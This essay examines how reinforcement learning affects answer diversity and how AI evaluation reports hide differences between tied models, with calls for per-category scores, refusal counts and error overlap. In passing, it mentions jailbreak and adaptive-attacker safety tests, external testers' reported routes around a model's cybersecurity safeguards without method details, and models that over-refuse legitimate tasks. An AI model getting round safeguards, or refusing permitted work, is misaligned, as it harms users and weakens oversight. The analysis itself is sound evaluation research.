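Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. A survey, *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), describes the evidence as sharply divided on whether this training narrows or widens the range of problems a model can solve.

One objection is that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses, since a model with 256 attempts may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that training encourages correct reasoning as well as correct final answers, and that ordinary pass@k misses the improvement in reasoning. Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning on the hardest solved questions in a school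 mathematics test. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 questions, and the trained model for 23. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the results on that test, but the sample is small.

Chen and colleagues accept that pass@k falls but dispute the conclusion. They sample eight answers per problem during training. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem cannot improve pass@256, but it can still narrow the model's answers and harm its performance elsewhere. When they trained only on problems with no correct answer among the eight, pass@256 rose above the starting model's level on difficult benchmarks.

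They also found that some problems the starting model had failed on all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training. Some of these results may be due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so testing it again could make the problem look newly solvable. The experiment restricted to unsolved problems is stronger evidence.

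Whether the range widens or narrows seems to depend on the starting model and the task. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics, its pass@1024 fell on most mathematics tests. But on BoxNet, a planning task it rarely solved at first, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly trained model improved both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics. When the model was first trained to imitate worked solutions, reinforcement learning only made it better at finding answers it could already reach.

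*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses mainly to problems that the starting model solves occasionally. Training may settle on a wrong approach to such a problem before the model happens to produce a correct one. When the model never solves a problem, training has no correct answer to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can overcome this obstacle.

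Test settings can also affect the result. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 from 51.2% to 48.3% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but the score rose slightly, from 63.3% to 64.2%, for one with 4 billion. Before training, 21.6% of the larger model's answers ran past the length limit, compared with 1.2% afterwards. The shorter answers may have hidden a loss of variety.

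*Steepest Paths First* (2026) found large apparent gains in coverage when the models answered without their usual reasoning format. When they used that format both before and after training, pass@256 on hard mathematics problems changed by at most 0.4 points. On a smaller set of especially hard problems, the versions before and after training did not solve exactly the same ones. A tie in pass@k can therefore hide differences in which problems each version solves, just as a tie in accuracy can.

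Cheng and colleagues also compared the approaches the models used. They collected 16 answers per question from each version of Qwen3-14B and had a language model group the answers by approach. Across 240 questions, the average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, a drop of 0.58 (95% interval 0.38 to 0.78). Training also changed which approaches the model used, since 12.7% of the trained model's answers used one that was absent from the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. Not all of these approaches were new, because an approach the starting model takes 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 answers.

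### Predicting individuals and predicting populations

Variety matters in a different way when researchers use models to simulate human behaviour. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on tasks such as predicting people's answers to personality questions and their choices in economic games. They scored each model on how well it predicted individuals and how closely the spread of its predictions matched the spread of human responses.

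The two goals can conflict. If 60% of a group answers 3 and 40% answers 4, and nothing else is known about its members, always predicting 3 is right 60% of the time. Predicting 3 and 4 in those proportions is right only 52% of the time, but it reproduces the group's distribution of answers.

BehaviorBench measures the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that the predicted answers would have to move to match the human distribution. On one task, models predicted answers to personality questions from a person's demographic details:

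| Model | Correct predictions | Distance from human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur-70B | 24.7% | 0.43 |
| Socrates-Llama3-8B-DPO | 24.7% | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.3% | 1.14 |
| Socrates-Llama3-8B-SFT | 24.0% | 0.55 |

With 1,000 predictions per model, the differences in accuracy are well within sampling error. The largest distance is more than twice the smallest, and a sociologist simulating a survey would have good reason to choose Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments.

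Overall rankings also differ. Centaur came second of the 20 models at matching distributions but eighteenth at predicting individuals. Claude Opus 4.6 came third for individuals and ninth for distributions, while GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth for individuals and eleventh for distributions. A model can do well at both, as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 did by ranking in the top three on each, but even these two gave less varied answers than people do. Huang and colleagues examined six general-purpose models more closely and found that they reproduced 53–70% of the human standard deviation, compared with 93% for Centaur.

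BehaviorBench compares finished models, so it doesn't measure how much of the narrowness comes from reinforcement learning. The two Socrates models provide limited evidence. The SFT version learned by imitating human responses, while the DPO version learned from comparisons between better and worse responses, a method related to KL-regularised reinforcement learning. The DPO version's distribution was further from the human distribution than the SFT version's on this task, but closer on several others.

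### When narrower answers are harmless or useful

Repeating a correct answer is harmless when it is the only one, or when several are equally good and the user needs only one. Repetition becomes a problem when the user wants alternatives, when a program can test many attempts, or when many people ask for ideas and receive the same one.

For harmful requests, consistency is often the goal. Raising a model's refusal rate from 80% to 99% cuts the chance that it complies at least once in ten attempts from 89% to about 10%. Most people would welcome this narrowing, and varying the wording of the refusals would add little. But consistency helps only if the response is right, since a model could also consistently comply with dangerous requests.

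d'Aliberti and colleagues make a related point about correct answers, warning that a different solution may be risky or costly even though it passes the checking program. A plan that satisfies every listed constraint could still waste money, for example. Sinha and colleagues likewise caution that methods for preserving variety can preserve undesirable outputs if the reward does not penalise them enough. A diversity score is therefore useful only alongside a judgement about which answers are acceptable.

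### Methods for preserving variety

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a small change to the reward, called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It takes the good answer z that the starting model finds most likely and gives every other good answer y the reward

R(z) + β × (ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)).

Substituting this into the formula for perfect training cancels π_ref(y), so all good answers end up equally likely. If one answer starts out 15 times as likely as another and β is 0.001, the rarer answer needs only 0.0027 more reward than the common one to become equally likely.

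Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by the answer's frequency in the group. If 12 of 16 correct answers are X and 4 are Y, each X receives a reward of 16/12 and each Y receives 16/4, so the total reward is the same for both solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues use replay, which stores one example of every distinct correct solution and trains the model on all of them equally. The model therefore keeps training on a solution even if it has stopped producing it.

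| Method | Measure | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARA | Distinct kinds of reply to a chat prompt | 3.88 | 4.14 or 4.62 |
| Dividing by frequency | Valid causal explanations found | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Dividing by frequency | Valid 3D structures found | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Replay | Effective number of graph colourings | 1.04 | 1.55 |

MARA's two results are for two directions of the KL penalty. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the larger result is clearly outside the noise. On a measure based on differences in meaning, MARA showed no improvement and the starting model still scored highest. In the task with "1" and "2", however, many MARA runs produced the two numbers almost equally often while remaining correct.

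Dividing by frequency produced the largest gains, on tasks where a program can list every valid answer. This method requires a way to tell which answers count as the same, and small groups give unreliable frequencies. Replay has a similar requirement, and it cannot preserve a solution that the model never finds. On a model with half a billion parameters, replay produced 1.9 times the effective number of solutions and a 90% higher pass@8 than one standard algorithm. When the testers removed an ingredient or a colour from a problem, models trained with replay were also more likely to have a valid alternative among their eight answers.

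Another proposal is to change the penalty. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to the standard KL divergence. One candidate is the forward KL divergence, which averages over the starting model's answers instead of the trained model's and so penalises the loss of answers that the starting model gave. GX-Chen and colleagues found that this change alone is not enough. With forward KL, the best solution is proportional to π_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a constant larger than any reward, so equally rewarded answers again keep their starting odds. In their experiments, they got reliable variety only with the change in rewards, whichever direction of the penalty they used.

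Chen and colleagues' method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, changes which problems the model trains on. For a problem with success probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate k × (1 − p)^(k−1). When k is 256, this rate is about 198 if p is 0.1%, but practically zero if p is 12.5%. The method estimates the rate for each problem and directs training towards problems where it is still high. On two difficult mathematics benchmarks, it improved average pass@k at every k they tested, while standard methods fell below the starting model at large k.

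## What evaluation reports disclose and what they would need to disclose

Readers can find out how two tied models differ only if someone publishes more than the totals. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues cited an analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their evaluation results in full. More recent audits of leaderboards and developers' own documents also find large gaps, but they measure documentation in general and do not count how often category scores are missing.

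### Audits of public documentation

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, assembled 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For each combination of model, benchmark and metric, they looked for the settings needed to repeat the test. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations. The temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, was missing for 93.9%. Without it, a reader can't tell how much a model's answers would vary if the test were repeated, or how much of a small gap between two models is noise.

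Developers documented their tests less thoroughly than independent testers did. In 180 cases, both had published a result for the same model on the same benchmark. The independent testers' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers' entries included none.

The audit also measured how many of 28 fields, such as purpose and known limitations, were filled in for each benchmark. The median was three fields, or 10.7%. This figure probably understates how well authors document their benchmarks, because much of the information comes from cards that a separate program writes automatically, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card. The median benchmark probably had none, so its fields could be empty even if its authors had documented it well.

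For 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, only the developer or only outsiders reported results. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5%. Many ties in this report involve gaps of one or two points. If the two scores come from different organisations, a difference in test set-up could easily create or remove such a tie.

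*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the public documentation of 50 models. Three language models rated the information on each topic as detailed, superficial or absent, by majority vote. Safety tests and critical risks made up 45% of the total score. Across the 50 models, the documentation lost 74% of the available points for deception, 62% for hallucination and 58% for child safety.

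Some of the largest developers, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, scored about 80%. A developer could get this score without publishing any category scores, because the judges looked for specific information on a topic and did not require a breakdown. For example, it could describe a refusal test in detail and report only a single overall rate.

Inconsistent section names make it harder for a program to collect any breakdowns that exist. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documentation for five leading models and 100 models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Information about evaluation appeared under 52 of those names.

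### Safety results in recent system cards

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, breaks down some safety results but not the broadest one:

| Safety test | Breakdown | Number of prompts | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests in 16 policy areas | Overall rate only | Not stated | ± margin |
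| Child safety, self-harm, disordered eating | A separate table for each | Not stated | ± margin |
| Elections | A separate table | 300 harmful, 300 harmless | ± margin |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Ambiguous questions and questions with evidence | Not stated | None |

The card reports that Fable 5.1 and its predecessor, Fable 5, were nearly tied on claude.ai, the company's consumer website, where they responded harmlessly to 99.53% and 99.54% of the single harmful requests. The website adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, to every conversation. Without it, the rates were 94.67% and 96.94%, so Fable 5.1 failed about 1.7 times as often as Fable 5. That difference matters to a company that builds its own product on the model and writes its own instructions. Anthropic ran both tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production.

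Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 also scored 1.67 points below Claude Opus 5, another recent model. Anthropic attributes most of this gap to requests about illegal substances, but the table has no separate score for them. If the 16 areas had equal numbers of prompts, Fable 5.1 would have to score more than 13 points below Opus 5 in this area to account for most of the gap. Anthropic adds that its grading was deliberately strict, and that many of the failing answers discouraged drug use while still giving procedural details. A score for this area, with counts of mild and serious failures, would let readers judge the problem themselves.

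Readers can't reliably work out the missing counts from the margins of error. Without the system prompt, the margin is ±0.73 points for Fable 5.1 and ±0.16 for Opus 5. If these were ordinary 95% margins for independent answers, they would imply about 3,600 answers from Fable 5.1 and 53,000 from Opus 5. The captions don't define the ± sign or explain the difference. On the election test, which is known to have 300 prompts, the margin of ±0.66 for a single failure is about what a 95% interval would give.

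The margins are very useful when tests are small. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time (±14 points) and Opus 5 69% of the time (±9 points), so the gap could easily be chance. In a new test of influence operations, Anthropic discloses that it generated ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios, so readers can allow for similarities between conversations from the same scenario.

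OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports scores by category for difficult requests, for six risks to users under 18, and for prompts that combine text and images. It gives 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. In a separate test, an automated attacker adapts to the model's replies, and the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. Plotting success against n shows how consistently the model refuses.

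The choice of prompts limits what these category scores can show about a new version. OpenAI built the set of difficult requests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Such a set gives a new model many chances to improve but includes few requests that the old model handled reliably and the new one might get wrong, so it is likely to understate any deterioration.

An older card shows how much a category table can add. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1 lists 13 category scores for each model. The unweighted means, calculated from those scores, are almost identical for the old and new reasoning models:

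| Category | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5.1-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.466 | 0.684 |
| Personal data | 0.966 | 1.000 |
| Harassment | 0.815 | 0.747 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.953 | 0.901 |
| Hate | 0.883 | 0.839 |
| Mean of the other eight | 0.928 | 0.914 |
| Mean of all 13 | 0.885 | 0.883 |

The new model scored higher in two categories, lower in ten and the same in one. A large gain on mental health offset many smaller losses, so the macro-average stayed the same while the worst-category score rose by almost 22 points.

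Readers need the number of prompts to judge whether the losses are real. If the two models' results were independent, the mental health gain would be statistically significant with about 40 prompts, but the harassment loss would need about 280. When a report doesn't give the number, readers can sometimes work it out from the scores. The five models in the table scored 1.000, 1.000, 0.922, 0.978 and 0.989 on extremism, and the smallest number of pass-or-fail prompts that fits all five scores is 90.

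Scores from different cards are even harder to compare. In its August 2026 update, OpenAI again gives category scores to three decimals, but warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable because its policies, graders and datasets change. A developer who wants to show what changed between two versions has to run both on the same test.

### What reporting standards ask for

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as a standard document to accompany a model. They encouraged developers to report results for subgroups, such as people of different ages. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026) argues that model cards and their successors suit generative models poorly because these documents don't systematically cover the choice of prompts, the randomness of answers or the handling of refusals.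 Each of these can change the result of a bias test.

Burnell and colleagues' four guidelines come closer to what a reader of tied scores needs:

1. Break results down by features of the problem that affect performance, or that researchers expect to, and explain how the total combines them.
2. Design benchmarks that vary these features systematically, and label each item accordingly.
3. Publish every system's recorded result on every item.
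4. Publish information about each item, including its labels.

The first guideline exposes cancellation between categories that someone thought of in advance. The third and fourth let other researchers look for differences that the original testers did not consider.

Reuel and colleagues propose storing such results in a hierarchy of five levels, rather than as just a model, a benchmark name and a number. The levels are a family of related benchmarks, a composite that combines several benchmarks, a single benchmark, a split and a metric. A split is a part of a benchmark, such as algebra within a mathematics test, so it corresponds to a category. In their example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is actually its accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

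The hierarchy has a place for category scores but does not require anyone to supply them. Reuel and colleagues deliberately made their cards permissive because developers have often ignored documentation schemes that require filling in new forms. Their system extracts what it can from existing sources and shows readers what is missing, but it cannot extract category scores that developers never published.

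Much of their data comes from Every Eval Ever, a common format and public repository for evaluation results. It can hold item-by-item outcomes as well as totals, and it accepts output from several widely used testing programs. If two developers both submitted item-level results, anyone could calculate how far their models' errors overlap. STREAM is a narrower reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk. Reuel and colleagues, who compared 15 earlier schemes and tools, judge that it partly covers what an evaluation report should contain.

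Official bodies support some of the same practices, such as worst-case statistics (the International Network) and repeated answers (NIST). But current rules seem to leave developers considerable freedom over what they publish. Anthropic lists the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act among the regimes its compliance framework covers, yet its card gives only an overall rate for 16 policy areas. This suggests that the company does not think either requires a public breakdown, although it may give regulators more detail than it publishes.

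### A minimum report

Six additions to the overall score would expose most of the differences that a tie can hide:

| What to publish | Difference it exposes |
|---|---|
| Each category's score, number of items and 95% interval | Strength in one category cancels weakness in another |
| The micro-average and the macro-average | The tie depends on the test's mix of items |
| Numbers of correct, wrong, declined and unreadable answers, and how the score treats each | One model makes mistakes where the other declines |
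| Numbers of items that both models fail and that only one fails | The models fail on different items |
| Churn since the previous version | Some users lose answers that used to be right |
| Diversity of answers, where several are acceptable | One model keeps repeating the same answer |

Scoring refusals has become more complicated because some products now replace a refusal with another model's answer. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request, Claude Opus 4.8 could answer instead. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Artificial Analysis included these answers in its scores. Another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks.

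How a report counts refusals can matter more than most differences between leading models. Suppose a model refuses 35% of its tasks and completes 60% of the rest, and a replacement model completes 40% of the refused ones. The score is 60% if refused tasks are excluded, 53% if the replacement's answers are included, and 39% if refusals count as failures. All three scores are legitimate, but a reader has to know which one the report gives.

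The overlap of errors is worth reporting even when one system is clearly better. Burnell and colleagues describe an AI system that outperformed six radiologists overall at screening for breast cancer but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the totals might replace its radiologists with the system. If it also saw the overlap, it would know that using both could catch more cancers.

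### The report applied to one tie

Imagine that a company is deciding whether to update its health assistant. The old and new versions each pass 800 of the 1,000 items in its test:

| Category | Items | Old version | New version | Gap, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General health questions | 600 | 480 (80%) | 504 (84%) | +4 ± 4.3 |
| Medicines | 200 | 160 (80%) | 150 (75%) | −5 ± 8.2 |
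| People in crisis | 100 | 88 (88%) | 70 (70%) | −18 ± 11.0 |
| Diet plans | 100 | 72 (72%) | 76 (76%) | +4 ± 12.1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 800 (80%) | 0 ± 3.5 |

The category scores show that the new version is much worse with people in crisis, and this gap remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for four categories. The differences in the other three categories could be due to chance, but a reader without the item counts and margins of error might take them just as seriously.

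The macro-average is 80% for the old version and 76.3% for the new one. This 3.7-point gap is within its margin of error of 4.7 points, so publishing both averages would only suggest a problem. Readers could at least see that the tie in aggregate scores depends on the large number of general questions.

Each version failed on 200 questions. The old version answered 180 of them wrongly and declined 20, whereas the new version answered 90 wrongly and declined 110. If the scoring program ignored refusals, the new version would lead by 89.9% to 81.6%. If 25 of the new version's 30 failures with people in crisis were refusals to talk, the developers would know that they need to correct excessive caution in that category, where it is a bigger problem than dangerous advice.

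Both versions failed on the same 110 items, and each failed on another 90 that the other passed. They therefore differed on 18% of the items despite their equal scores.

The company asks both versions every question 50 times to separate lasting changes from chance. It finds that the new version does reliably better on 60 questions and reliably worse on 50, for a churn of 11%. Twenty of those 50 questions concern people in crisis. The other 30 are spread across the remaining categories, whose scores alone gave no clear sign of a loss.

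Finally, the company examines the diet plans, since many different plans can suit the same person. The old version has a pairwise diversity of 0.80, equivalent to about 5 equally common plans per request, and the new version has 0.15, equivalent to about 1.2. The new version's plans are about as likely to be acceptable as the old version's, but a user who dislikes the first plan and asks for another will probably get the same one again.

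With the full report, the company could keep the old version for people in crisis and test a less cautious update before replacing it. The two totals alone would have given it no reason to prefer either version.

### Objections to fuller reporting

Four of the six additions don't require running the new model again. A developer who has run a test can calculate category scores, both averages and the number of refusals from the existing results. Calculating the overlap also requires item-level results from the comparison model, which the developer may have to run. Labelling the items can take a lot of work, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge, but the benchmark's creators have to do it only once.

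Churn and diversity are more expensive to measure because they require repeated answers. Testing every item 50 times would take the health company 50,000 answers from each version. Testing a random sample of 200 items instead would take 10,000 per version and estimate a churn of 11% to within about 4 points. Answering each of the 100 diet plan requests ten times would add only 1,000 answers per version. Long agent tasks can cost far more per attempt, so a developer might reasonably repeat only the most consequential ones.

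If testers publish their questions, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores will overstate what the models can do. Testers can still publish results for each item without releasing the questions. A file that lists each item's identifier, category and outcome for each model is enough to calculate category scores and how much the models' results overlap. It should leave out the models' answers, since an answer marked correct would reveal the key.

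Outsiders who see only this file cannot check whether the questions are sensible or the categories accurate, but an independent auditor with access to the private items could. Testers can also measure the effect of familiar material directly. In its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker program that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Separate scores for the two halves would show how much of the model's resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks.

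Item-level results from a safety test may include a prompt that defeats a safeguard or instructions for making a weapon. Burnell and colleagues accept that some results cannot be public. A developer can give vetted researchers or a government institute controlled access to the prompts and answers, and publish only the counts.

Anthropic's account of an external test shows that a public report can let readers assess how serious safeguard failures were without revealing a usable method. The testers reported 11 possible ways around Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic says that one was permitted use and six produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers obtained an exploit only with help from a less capable model.

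Attackers could use even category scores to find where a model is weakest. This is a concern when a weakness is severe and unfixed, and a developer might delay publishing that score until it has fixed the problem. For most categories the risk seems small, because anyone with access to the model can try a few requests in each one. Customers and regulators usually have fewer chances to test the model systematically, so they gain more from a published table than attackers do.

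A developer could test many ways of grouping the items and publish the one that makes its model look best. Vladimirova and colleagues show a similar problem with the choice of prompt. They tested how often Qwen2.5-7B used stereotyped words when writing about Christian and Muslim men and women. The rate was above a 5% threshold for all four groups when the model continued a story, and below it for all four when the model wrote a personnel memo. An auditor who used only one kind of prompt could honestly report either result, depending on which kind they chose.

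The remedy is to fix the categories, the scoring rule and the weights before running the test, and to publish every category afterwards. A developer can still add categories later, as long as it labels them as exploratory in the report. A public, dated plan would let outsiders check whether the developer did this. The cards that Reuel and colleagues designed have a field for a link to such a plan, but that field was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

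Fixed categories may still have arbitrary boundaries, so it helps to know whether the findings hold under another grouping. *Who Defines "Best"?* used language models to sort user prompts from Arena by topic, and repeated this with between 100 and 600 initial clusters. It then compared which prompts fell into the topics where model rankings differed most and least from the overall ranking. The groupings agreed on 86% of the prompts. Broad patterns were therefore fairly stable, but results for individual topics may depend on where the boundaries fall.

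Many readers have little time and want a clear answer. Everyone in policy whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed stressed this need, so the researchers' cards open with a short summary in plain language. Readers who want the settings and technical details can switch to a fuller view. A developer could similarly keep the overall score as a headline and put the score for the worst category beside it.

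A single score can use weights other than the test's own. *Who Defines "Best"?* presents an interface in which users choose the topics they care about, set the weight of each and see how the ranking changes. About 30% of the Arena prompts concerned software and AI development, so the overall ranking gives those topics more weight than many users would want. Ten practitioners tried the interface, and their comments suggest that it helped them read rankings more critically. The study was too small to show whether it would help them choose better models.

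With such weights, the version of the health assistant that scores higher depends on where it is used. For a clinic whose messages are 40% about crises, 40% about medicines and 20% about general health, the old version's expected score is 83.2% and the new version's is 74.8%. For a fitness website with 70% general questions and 30% diet plans, the expected scores are 77.6% for the old version and 81.6% for the new one.

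Custom scores need margins too, especially when a reader gives a large weight to a small category. The clinic's gap of 8.4 points is larger than its margin of 5.6, so the clinic has good reason to keep the old version. The website's gap of 4 points is within its margin of 4.7, so the two versions are still tied for the website.
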